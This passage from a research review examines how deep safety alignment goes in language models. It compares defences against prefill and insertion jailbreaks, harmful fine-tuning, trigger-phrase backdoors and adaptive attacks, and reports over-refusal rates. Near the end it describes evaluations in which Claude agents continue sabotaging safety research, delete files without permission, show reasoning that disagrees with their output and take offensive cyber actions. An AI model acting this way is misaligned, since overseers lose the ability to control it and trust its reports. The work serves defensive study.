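| | SafeProbing | 69.0 / 72.5 | 37.5 / 53.4 |
| | LAT | 5.2 / 0.0 | 10.3 / 3.1 |
| | Two-way training | 4.4 / 0.2 | 1.6 / 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 85.8 / 82.5 | 47.5 / 43.4 |
| | Circuit breakers | 0.0 / 0.2 | 1.6 / 0.9 |
| | SafeProbing | 14.2 / 14.0 | 12.2 / 20.3 |
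| | Two-way training | 0.0 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 88.1 / 87.7 | 52.5 / 45.0 |
| | SafeProbing | 3.3 / 4.8 | 3.4 / 18.1 |
| | Two-way training | 11.7 / 5.2 | 15.9 / 5.0 |

Two-way training helped greatly on every model, but it was clearly the best method only on Llama, and even there LAT did about as well on AdvBench. On Mistral, circuit breakers were slightly better. On Qwen, the HarmBench ranking depends on the judge. Ordinary DPO on pairs of complete safe and unsafe answers did almost nothing, and attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time on AdvBench for both Llama and Qwen. Yuan and colleagues had found much the same with DPO.

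The Llama and Mistral comparisons are not like for like. Park and Kim used circuit-breaker and LAT models supplied by their developers, who had built the Llama versions on Llama 3 and the circuit-breaker Mistral version on an older Mistral release. Those developers had also not trained against inserted phrases, whereas two-way training used the same phrase as the test. The HarmBench column deserves more weight than the AdvBench column, which seems to include requests from training. Park and Kim describe setting aside 104 AdvBench requests for testing, but a rate of 0.19% corresponds to one request in 520, the size of the entire set.

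Further tests on Llama make it unlikely that the model had only memorised one phrase. Seven different phrases produced harmful answers to between 20% and 90% of AdvBench requests before training, and to at most 0.2% afterwards. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained the same way, the rate of harmful answers fell from 82.1% to zero, as judged by Llama Guard. Training only in English also helped in Korean and Swahili.

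On Qwen, the protection extended to prefills at the start of the answer, and the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from about 85% to below 5%. Park and Kim list this among unseen attacks, but the prefill was the training phrase moved to the start of the answer. Mistral's results for the same prefill are harder to interpret. On JailbreakBench, the success rate fell from 54% to 3% when scored by Llama Guard, but only from 75% to 63% when scored by OpenAI's service. Park and Kim suggest that the trained model writes some partly harmful text before it recovers. If so, the two judges score late recoveries differently, and a late recovery might not be good enough for a user who has already read the harmful part. The inserted phrase alone can't explain the 63%, because OpenAI's service flagged fewer than 5% of Qwen's AdvBench answers that began with the same phrase.

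General knowledge scores barely moved, but refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 5.2% to 11.6% on Llama and from 4.0% to 11.6% on Qwen, while falling slightly on Mistral. The paper describes the over-refusal as minimal, which seems to understate it, since the rate more than doubled in two of the three models.

### A refusing state that did not protect the model

A model may abandon a refusal easily because its internal state was not really one of refusal. To check this, Park and Kim averaged the last-layer activations of refusing answers and subtracted the average for complying ones, which gave them a direction in activation space. The closer a model's current activations lie to that direction, the more its state resembles refusal.

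Just before the insertion, most answers were in a strongly refusal-like state, but the insertion still worked. On Mistral, it worked best on the answers that most resembled refusal. In the paper's phrase, the model "refused but did not resist". Park and Kim followed Mistral's activations token by token and found that the activations moved from the refusing region to the complying one exactly where the harmful phrase was inserted, and stayed there.

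This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the activations before an insertion reflect what the model was about to write. After the insertion, the network computes new activations from the new text, and ordinary training has not taught it to return to its earlier answer. The comparison also mixes insertions at different steps, and early insertions are generally more effective. If Mistral's state resembled refusal most strongly early in the answer, the position of the insertion alone could explain the pattern.

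Other work nevertheless suggests the same. Chua and colleagues studied prompt-based jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts reworded by PAIR activated the refusal direction before the answer began, yet the model complied, apparently because the rewording had suppressed its recognition of harm. The signals for harm and refusal were both strong over the first 32 tokens of the harmful answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal came too late to change the course already set by the prompt.

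A direction computed from two averages may also be a crude measure. Kwon looked for one that would separate refusing from complying runs of a small Qwen model after a harmful prefill. Across 29 layers and the first four written tokens, the best direction ranked a refusing run above a complying one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Strengthening the direction at that layer restored no refusals, and doing so at an earlier layer restored at most 7%. A probe with trained weights predicted the outcome better in every Qwen model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though not in a model from another family. So Park and Kim's result counts against using similarity to an average refusal as a safety measure, but some other feature of the internal state might still predict which models resist. The probes on role markers don't settle this, because they tested for harm and not for whether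 the model would stop.

After two-way training, the same insertions still disturbed Mistral's activations, but the activations returned to the refusing region within two or three tokens, and the attack succeeded less than 8% of the time at every position. The training changed how the model responded to a disturbance, so a measurement taken before the insertion would not have shown the change.

### Whether depth is the wrong notion

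A defender of deep alignment can reply to both papers that the goal was always to recover from a bad state. Qi and colleagues defined deep alignment as the ability to recover from "harmful starting conditions", and a half-written refusal followed by harmful text is such a condition, because the model receives it as the answer so far, just as it would a prefill. Young's definition of recoverability likewise allows any collection of adversarial openings, including mixed ones. On this reading, the insertion tests reveal a gap in the training data but don't undermine the concept of deep alignment.

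The reply is right about the words, but the mathematics that came with them was narrower. Qi and colleagues ask for

P(hₖ₊₁, hₖ₊₂, … | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

to be low for every k, or at least up to a large one. Each of these conditions concerns an answer that has been harmful from its first token. A model could satisfy all of them and still fail after a refusal that turns harmful, and the recovery examples built on this formula contain no such case. The experiments bear this out, since the Llama 2 model that failed on 9.0% of 50-token harmful starts failed on 22.3% of insertions of the same length. It would therefore be misleading to sum up a model's safety as recovery "to a depth of 100 tokens". The number describes one family of bad states.

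However, depth still matters after insertion training. The failure rate from a harmful start rose from 6.5% to 21.2% as the start grew from 25 to 100 tokens.

The papers disagree about how much an insertion's position matters. For Llama 3.1, Park and Kim found that insertions stopped working after about seven tokens, while Lyu and colleagues still succeeded 18% to 35% of the time at random positions, even after training the model on harmful starts. The size of the insertion probably explains much of this. A short phrase may change the answer only near its beginning, whereas 25 or more tokens of real instructions can redirect it at any point. Lyu and colleagues also measured success by counting refusal keywords, which will have widened the difference. In one answer that Park and Kim print, the trained Llama model follows the insertion with an explanation of how to write secure software and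 never uses a refusal phrase. Park and Kim's classifiers can count that answer as safe, but a search for refusal phrases would not.

There is also the practical objection that someone who can write part of the model's answer has little reason to include a refusal, because a harmful start alone works just as well against an ordinary model. Inserting harmful text after a refusal becomes attractive only against a model that has learned to recover from harmful starts. These insertions would matter more if models often switched from refusing to giving harmful text on their own, or if a prompt could make them do so, but neither paper measures how often that happens. Lyu and colleagues suggest that prompt attacks could aim for such a switch, which remains a prediction.

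### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Almost every result above comes from a fixed test, in which the attack was chosen before the defence was trained or without regard to how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew how each defence worked and had ample computing power to adapt to it. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

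Circuit breakers were among the twelve defenses. In Park and Kim's test, insertions on Mistral with circuit breakers succeeded only 0.9% to 1.6% of the time on HarmBench. The adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against them on every HarmBench request tested. The attacks differed, and the underlying models may have too, so the results do not contradict each other. But the low rate in Park and Kim's test did not mean that circuit breakers resist attacks in general.

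None of the twelve defences trained models to recover from harmful text, so the finding does not automatically apply to methods that do, though the explanation may well. Nasr and colleagues compare the failures with the history of image classifiers, where training on attacks computed in advance did not protect against new ones. Only methods that searched for the worst attack during training gave meaningful protection, and only against the kind of attack they searched for. Training on recovery examples with random cuts involves no search. Two-way training searches for new failures between rounds, but always with the same phrase. Adversarial safety alignment searches at every step, which is its best feature by this comparison, but it covers only 32 positions for one fixed text.

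Lyu and colleagues also train on the worst of 32 positions but report success rates for random ones, which makes the test easier than the training. With insertion training at 50 tokens, the model fails 3.4% of the time at a random position. If failures were independent, an attacker who tried 32 positions would succeed about 67% of the time. Failures are surely not independent, since some requests are harder for the model than others, so the true figure is between 3.4% and 67%. Reporting the worst position for each request would narrow that range with little extra work.

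Passing an automated adaptive test would not prove that a defence is robust either. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who found a way past every defence they faced. On a subset of the same scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Fixed tests are still useful for showing that a defence fails and for comparing two training objectives under equal conditions. Lyu and colleagues use them mainly for comparison.

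The attackers in that study could write only the prompt or the material the model read. Someone who runs an open model can also insert text into the answer, again each time the model recovers. Park and Kim tried up to three insertions, ten tokens apart, and the trained Llama model gave harmful answers in at most 2% of cases. The phrase and spacing never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would fare against someone who chose each insertion after reading its last recovery.

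## Guarding the first tokens instead of reaching past them

Recovery examples, reset tokens and insertion training all try to make a model safer once its answer has gone wrong. The opposite approach is to accept that the first few tokens decide most of the answer, and to protect or improve them. This is particularly well suited to defending an aligned model against fine-tuning on harmful data, because that changes the opening of its answers first.

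### Where harmful fine-tuning does its damage

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The share of HEx-PHI requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. By then the model had seen each example only three or four times.

Three per-token measurements were largest over the first few tokens: the loss on the training answers, the size of its gradient, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the aligned model it started from. After a harmful request, the aligned model gives an opening like "Sure" a very low probability, so that token has a high loss and a strong gradient. Once the harmful opening is in place, the model already assigns the rest of the answer a fairly high probability, so training has much less to change.

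Fine-tuning on harmless data can do some of the same damage. Aligned models often open ordinary answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many fine-tuning datasets start straight away. The model assigns too much probability to its stock phrase, so the first tokens again produce the largest gradients. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large updates also disturb the refusal openings at the same positions. Consistent with this, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) reached 13.6% after ten updates on database queries and 22.1% after ten on dialogue summaries, about nine tenths of the total rise after more than 600 updates. *DataShield* (2026), a method for filtering harmless training data, similarly reports that the harmless samples that most weakened safety shifted the model's predictions mainly in the opening tokens.

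But the damage extends past the opening tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, compared a fine-tuned model with a safe one and a deliberately unsafe one. The first few tokens shifted most strongly towards the unsafe model, but some later tokens shifted the same way. When they left the first five tokens of every training answer out of the loss, the model became safer but less useful, because the opening of an ordinary answer also carries information about the task.

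### A loss that slows change at the opening

Qi and colleagues keep the opening tokens in the loss but limit how far training can move them. For a training answer y, they minimise

Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log(1 + e^(βₜΔₜ)), with Δₜ = log P₀(yₜ) − log P(yₜ)

where P is the model in training and P₀ the aligned model it started from. Both probabilities take the request and the earlier tokens as given. The gradient is easier to interpret. Each token contributes its ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight

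wₜ = 2 / (1 + Rₜ^βₜ)

where Rₜ = P(yₜ)/P₀(yₜ), the number of times likelier the token has become. At the start, R is 1 and every weight is 1, so training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes likelier than it was in the aligned model, its weight shrinks towards zero, and β controls how quickly. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

Suppose the aligned model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.001 and fine-tuning has raised this to 0.1. R is then 100, and 100 to the power of 0.5 is 10, so the weight is 2/11, or about 0.18. The same hundredfold rise at the second token would give a weight of 2/10,001, which nearly stops training on that token. At the sixth token, the weight would be 0.77.

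The loss does not require labels showing which examples are harmful. If the aligned model already gave a token a probability of 0.5, the probability can at most double, so the weight stays at 0.4 or above even with β = 2. Plausible openings therefore remain easy to learn, while openings that had a probability near zero under the aligned model become much harder to learn, whether they are harmful or merely unusual. The weight never quite reaches zero, so the loss slows the change but does not prevent it.

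### Results on Llama 2 and Gemma

The table gives ASR in percent after three kinds of fine-tuning attack. Before fine-tuning, every rate was below 2%.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary loss | Llama 2, constrained loss | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
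| Hidden trigger phrase, tested with the trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |

The models could still learn ordinary tasks with the constrained loss. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered Llama's scores on dialogue summaries and database queries by at most 1.6 points. The gap was larger on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%, about a quarter less improvement. Gemma's scores on all three tasks stayed within 0.6 points of those from ordinary fine-tuning.

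To check that the position of the limits mattered, Qi and colleagues also used the same β at every token of Llama's answers.

| Limits | ASR, harmful answers | ASR, trigger phrase | Summary score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on tokens 1–5, weak later | 4.6 | 10.9 | 50.1 | 37.4 |
| Weak everywhere (β = 0.1) | 86.2 | 74.4 | 51.7 | 39.4 |
| Medium everywhere (β = 0.5) | 7.2 | 24.3 | 49.8 | 34.8 |
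| Strong everywhere (β = 2) | 0.5 | 1.4 | 42.5 | 2.1 |

The top two rows differ only in the limits on the first five tokens, yet ASR on harmful answers is 4.6% in one and 86.2% in the other. This is the best evidence that changes to the opening cause the damage rather than just accompany it. It doesn't prove that limits would work only on the opening, since no version had strong limits on five later tokens instead. Strong limits everywhere were safest but left Llama worse at mathematics than before it was fine-tuned.

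The results also depend on warming up the learning rate. Every weight begins at 1, so the first updates are as dangerous as those in ordinary fine-tuning, where six updates are enough to undo the alignment. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. Without this warm-up, the constrained loss let ASR rise to 29.1% on harmful answers and 69.6% on the obedience examples. Warm-up alone did not help against harmful answers, since ordinary fine-tuning with it still reached an ASR of 89.4%.

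For harmless data, the warm-up was nearly sufficient by itself. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama's ASR was 23.4% with the ordinary loss and no warm-up, 3.8% with the ordinary loss and a warm-up, and 3.2% with the constrained loss and a warm-up. For database queries, the ASR with a warm-up was 3.3% with the ordinary loss and 3.2% with the constrained loss. The main results give a warm-up only to the constrained loss, which makes that loss look more necessary for harmless fine-tuning than it was.

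### Longer training and newer models

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tested the constrained loss on newer models, using training sets of 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. They compared the loss with their own method, which limits probability changes throughout the answer, but only for about 50 "safety tokens", such as "I" and "cannot". The table shows results, in percent, after training on GSM8K.

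| Model | Fine-tuning | ASR, StrongREJECT | ASR, HarmBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 71.3 | 94.5 | 81.7 |
| | Constrained loss | 10.9 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| | Safety tokens | 9.3 | 29.5 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 81.5 | 87.0 | 75.6 |
| | Constrained loss | 61.3 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| | Safety tokens | 1.0 | 0.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 89.5 | 86.0 | 75.7 |
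| | Constrained loss | 26.5 | 42.5 | 78.6 |
| | Safety tokens | 12.1 | 14.5 | 79.8 |

The constrained loss did much worse here than in the original experiments. It barely protected Llama 3.1, and Qwen's accuracy in mathematics did not improve on the 56.6% it had before fine-tuning. Longer training may be one reason, because the loss only slows change and enough updates eventually overcome it. Wang and colleagues made about 7,500 small updates, whereas the original attack with 100 harmful answers took at most about 50.

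In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) got results between these. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 20 passes through smaller datasets that were again 10% harmful. The constrained loss cut the average share of harmful answers from 70.7% to 25.1%. On one of the tasks, the share rose from 21.5% to 33.3% as the harmful portion of the data grew from 5% to 30%.

Lu and colleagues' own method focuses even more narrowly on the start of the answer. The provider picks eight harmful requests and records the network's final internal state at the end of each, from which the network computes the first token of the answer. During fine-tuning, an extra loss penalises any drift from the recorded states. This reduced the average share of harmful answers to 5.7%, with no loss of average task performance. Using a single recorded request worked almost as well. Constraining the first position can therefore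 work very well, perhaps because this method does so on harmful requests that the provider chose, while the constrained loss acts only on the customer's examples.

### Refusals that start and do not last

A refusal that starts at the first token is only useful if the model finishes it. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes a defence in which an aligned model writes the first 15 tokens of each answer and the fine-tuned model writes the rest. It reports that this blocks some fine-tuning attacks, but that others take effect later in the answer.

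Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, measured how often a refusal fails after it has begun. They fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful examples, without any defence, and grouped 110 requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal. For 22 of the 32 requests where that probability was at least 90%, the answer began as a refusal and then became harmful. The base models in the original prefix experiment mostly completed a refusal once it had started. Harmful fine-tuning can evidently weaken that tendency too, so an opening refusal is a less reliable sign of a safe answer in a fine-tuned model than in a base model.

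The remedy adds two terms to the customer's training objective, using eight harmful requests supplied by the provider. One term keeps the probability distribution for the first token close to the aligned model's, and the other trains the model on complete refusals. Using both terms beat using either alone in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark, and lowered the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. The model refused only 2.7% of harmless XSTest questions.

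Guarding the first tokens does not teach a model to turn back from harmful text. Even training on complete refusals doesn't teach this, because the later tokens always follow the start of a refusal. The constrained loss keeps the first few tokens close to the aligned model's but constrains later ones only loosely, so fine-tuning on harmful answers can still make harmful continuations more likely. Someone who supplied the first five tokens would bypass the positions the loss protects most. Qi and colleagues did not report prefill tests on the constrained models.

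Even a strong limit on later tokens would only preserve the aligned model's behavior there, and after a harmful opening that model often continues. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with harmful training answers, because the aligned reference model also receives the harmful text as input and becomes less likely to refuse. They mixed in predictions that the reference model made without the user's request. In one experiment, this cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 51.5% to 10.5%, a larger improvement than any other part of the method produced.

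Guarding the opening is compatible with recovery training. Qi and colleagues applied the constrained loss to their recovery-trained Llama model. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, ASR was 5.2%, about the same as the 4.6% without recovery training. Adding recovery training lowered ASR from 8.1% to 3.0% for the obedience examples but raised it from 10.9% to 12.7% for the trigger phrase. Recovery training alone had given some protection against fine-tuning, but combining it with the constrained loss brought no consistent further gain.

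### Putting a decision before the answer

Safety training can also improve the first tokens themselves. *SAFEPATH* (2025) trains reasoning models to begin their thinking about harmful requests with the sentence "Let's think about safety first", and leaves the rest of the reasoning unconstrained. It reports that models sometimes repeat the sentence in the middle of their reasoning, although training placed it only at the start.

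*ShallowDefend*, which researchers at UC Davis and Microsoft published in October 2026, replaces the stock refusal with a written decision. Before each reply, the model writes one line on what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a second line with the word COMPLY or REFUSE. The method is meant to counter multi-turn attacks, in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent.

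The training conversations are half attacks and half harmless chats, so the correct decision for each is known in advance. The reward is 1 if the decision in the last turn is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. If no reply were required, a model could earn the reward by writing REFUSE and stopping. A second version has a classifier judge the reply instead, and also lets the model redirect the user to something safe. In both versions, reinforcement learning compares 16 attempts at each conversation and updates the model only on the final turn, which contains the harmful request in attack conversations.

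The table shows the percentage of safe answers, averaged over five sets of multi-turn attacks and separately for the human-written set (MHJ). The last column for each model gives refusals on XSB, a test of over-refusal.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B, average | MHJ | XSB refusals | Qwen3 8B, average | MHJ | XSB refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 46.1 | 22.3 | 15.6 |
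| Written decision, no training | 66.3 | 44.3 | 33.8 | 71.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 |
| Trained on the decision | 90.4 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 93.4 | 75.2 | 56.8 |
| Trained with the classifier | 92.9 | 71.1 | 50.0 | 87.6 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| Best other method by average | 86.3 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 85.7 | 61.5 | 40.9 |

Asking for a decision raised the average by about 6 points on Llama and 26 on Qwen, and training on the decision then added about 24 and 22 more. Qwen's refusals on XSB rose from 15.6% to 56.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the loss of helpfulness is modest. The best competing methods also refused many harmless requests, so part of this increase seems to be a side effect of resisting multi-turn attacks with current methods. The attacks were scripted in advance, and a person who could react to the model's replies might do better.

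The decision line mattered more than the assessment. When the team trained a version without the decision line, safety fell on every set of attacks, and on the human-written ones it fell below that of the undefended model. Removing the assessment reduced safety less and mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Supplying or bypassing the decision

The paper argues that training changed the assessment and decision rather than a refusal prefix, because the KL curve described earlier peaks near the decision. But the researchers computed that curve on the original model's plain answer, which contains no assessment or decision. They marked the decision at the position where it would normally fall in the trained model's own writing. The curve therefore provides little evidence about what happens at a real decision.

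The researchers have better evidence from tests in which they wrote the assessment and decision themselves. Even the untrained models replied safely every time when the supplied decision was REFUSE, but they became far less safe when it was COMPLY, so the decision does control the reply. After COMPLY, the trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones, and one Llama version was almost unaffected, so training had evidently changed the replies as well as the decisions.

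They then supplied a REFUSE decision followed by the first tokens of a harmful reply. A handful of harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama models resisted short openings well and weakened gradually as the openings got longer. On Qwen3, training made only a small difference, and none with longer openings. This test resembles inserting harmful text into a refusal, except that the refusal here is an explicit decision. None of these tests skipped the assessment and decision altogether by starting the trained model's answer with harmful text.

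Random sampling was a less serious threat. In 1,248 samples per model at varied settings, the trained models switched to COMPLY at most 0.2% of the time. The untrained Llama model switched in only a few answers, but about two thirds of those were harmful. An early decision can thus make a model much more reliable when it writes the whole answer itself, even if it offers limited help once someone else has written part of it.

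### Who has to apply the guard

The constrained loss is for companies that sell fine-tuning. In services such as OpenAI's, the customer uploads examples and the company runs the training, so the company can choose the loss. The loss requires only the aligned model's probabilities for the customer's answers, and nobody has to decide which examples are harmful. The methods of Lu and colleagues and of Tian and colleagues also assume that the provider controls training. Lu and colleagues note that their method does not directly address jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged.

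Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss. They can also leave out the instructions that make a *ShallowDefend* model write its decision, or write the decision themselves. Other researchers have tried to make the weights resistant to fine-tuning before release, but *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites evidence that attackers who adapt their fine-tuning defeat this whole class of defences. The paper assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals, and tries instead to change what the model then produces.

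## Production models: rewards on whole answers and tests from a bad start

Nearly all the training methods above come from experiments on open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Companies publish less about the safety training of their largest models, but OpenAI has explained part of it for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company stopped rewarding refusals as such and began rewarding the most helpful answer its safety rules allow.

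### Safe completions instead of refusals

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either answer in full or decline. This works badly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The paper gives two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one, although answering either would have been equally dangerous.

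GPT-5 first learned from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scored each complete answer with

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows OpenAI's written policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a borderline case. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps in another way, such as pointing to a safer route to the same goal.

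The table shows how this works, with made-up scores for four answers to a risky request.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and a safer alternative | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

A reward for refusing correctly would have favoured the third answer, which now gets very little. Multiplying the scores also matters. If OpenAI added them, the full instructions would get 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

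OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. Previously, the model had to refuse if the user seemed to be seeking advice on wrongdoing. Now the test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may outline well-known methods of car theft but not give usable instructions. If a user announces a plan to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information it would otherwise provide.

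To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, an automated grader rated the safe-completion version safer than the other version on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest. GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

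Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity. The last column leaves out ties.

| Models | Safety training | Safe answers (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Refusals | 87 | 30 |
| | Safe completions | 90 | 53 |
| o3 | Refusals | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | Safe completions | 90 | 56 |

The new models' failures were also less serious. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

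The automated helpfulness scores are less informative than the human ones because their four-point scale defines a bare refusal as the lowest score. In the matched pair, safe-completion training raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than one point. This increase mainly shows that the model explained its refusals or offered alternatives.

### Graded on answers it starts itself

This training never starts the model partway through a harmful answer, so, as in earlier reinforcement learning, a model that starts well gets little practice at recovering from a harmful start. The paper's experiments don't supply a harmful opening either, so they don't show how deep GPT-5's alignment is.

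A rough calculation shows that the incentive to recover from a harmful start would be weak. Suppose one answer in a thousand starts harmfully, and the model gets a reward of 0.5 for turning back and 0 for continuing. Learning to turn back every time would raise the average reward by at most 0.0005. Improving ordinary refusals from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise it by about 0.1, two hundred times as much. Young's zero-gradient argument does not quite apply here, because a score based on severity can reward an answer for stopping early.

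Safe completion might still deepen alignment in another way. A refusal is decided in its first few words, but a general answer on a risky subject has to stay general for hundreds of tokens, and one specific figure near the end can make it unsafe. The tokens that determine the safety score then occur throughout the answer, so training should affect all of them. This would teach the model to keep a good answer from turning bad, which is a different skill from recovering after a bad start. Checking whether training has this effect would require per-token measurements or prefill tests on GPT-5, and the paper reports neither.

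The reward also doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so GPT-5 can start to plan a harmful answer, reconsider, and still receive the full reward. In the RECAP experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers improved recovery from unsafe reasoning, but less than training from unsafe starts did.

### What a model should recover to

Recovery examples teach models to give a stock refusal, which is easy to train and count but isn't always the best way to continue.

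Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous together, and the model has just named two that produce a poisonous gas. If it stops there, the user doesn't learn how to avoid producing the gas or what to do after breathing it in, so continuing would be safer. Young's remark that finishing an answer can be better than stopping halfway seems right in a case like this. It would be wrong for weapon instructions, where further detail only adds to the harm.

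To tell these cases apart, the safe-completion reward suggests writing the most helpful continuation that adds no further harm. This could be a general explanation for a dual-use question, and would be a short refusal for a user who plainly means harm. *Selective* methods fall between these two responses, such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), which keeps the refusal but steers the model towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

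Applying the rule to bad starts would mean replacing the stock refusals in recovery examples with answers suited to each request, or running reinforcement learning from harmful openings with a reward like h × s. It is unclear whether models would learn this as reliably, since pretraining helps less with tailored explanations than with stock refusals. Evaluators would also have to drop tests that search for refusal phrases.

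If the supplied opening already contains the key harmful detail, s and the reward are both 0 whatever the model writes next, so the reward gives it no incentive to stop. Scoring only the text that the model wrote would restore that incentive, although the user would still have the detail.

Agents, which can use tools as well as write text, can sometimes do better. An agent that has deleted a file may be able to restore it, and it can tell its user what happened. Just stopping would be a poor recovery if it left a database half converted or an earlier mistake undisclosed.

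### Agents that take over a sabotage attempt

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tests agents that start partway through an act of sabotage. The models work as research agents inside a simulated AI company, across 297 scenarios. A separate model first writes a realistic record of reasoning and actions that begin to sabotage a safety project. The evaluators cut this record at various points and give it to the tested model as the history of its task. The model can then continue the sabotage, or report and correct it. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user has not asked for anything harmful, so simply refusing to continue would be only a limited success.

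The institute tested four of Anthropic's Claude models this way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the four sabotaged research without such a start, so the ordinary test would not have revealed these differences.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports a later round of tests. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model's reasoning and its visible output disagreed, which the institute treats as a sign of covert behaviour. It covers only cases in which the model continued the sabotage and the supplied record included reasoning.

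| Model | Continued the sabotage (%) | Reasoning and output disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 14 | 69 |
| Mythos Preview | 2 | 68 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 15 |

Mythos 5 was clearly the worst of the four. The other three rates are too close to rank, and their figures in the last column presumably rest on few cases. The two rounds are not comparable, because the first used pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, while the second used the released versions and new methods for making the scenarios realistic. The 14% figure also does not imply an 86% recovery rate, because a model can stop sabotaging a project without correcting or reporting the earlier sabotage.

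The institute is cautious about applying this result to real use, where a model may never encounter such a record. But similar situations could arise when one model takes over a task from another, when small misdeeds grow into larger ones, or when a user's intentions become clear only halfway through. Models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in untested settings, though the institute considers that link unproven.

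Anthropic measures something similar in its own audits. An investigator model carries out about 2,900 investigations of each Claude model. In some of them it inserts whole harmful turns and presents them as the Claude model's own, and a judge model scores the behaviour that follows. Mythos 5 did about as badly as the older Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, although its overall alignment was close to theirs. Anthropic does not consider the weakness "fully novel or actively dangerous". It found a milder form of the same pattern in Sonnet 5, which was better than Sonnet 4.6 in most respects but slightly worse at resisting prefills.

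In other tests, Anthropic resampled real coding sessions in which Claude models had acted destructively, for example by deleting files without permission. It flagged only 1–2% of sessions, but both Mythos models seemed more prone to such actions than Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5's actions tended to have a larger impact. This mainly tests whether a model acts destructively again in the same circumstances, not whether it recovers afterwards.

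In another case, Anthropic studied the transcript of a cybersecurity exercise in which a model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The researchers edited the transcript to make this more obvious. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. This is only one transcript, but it shows that correcting an agent's mistaken belief may not be enough to change its actions.

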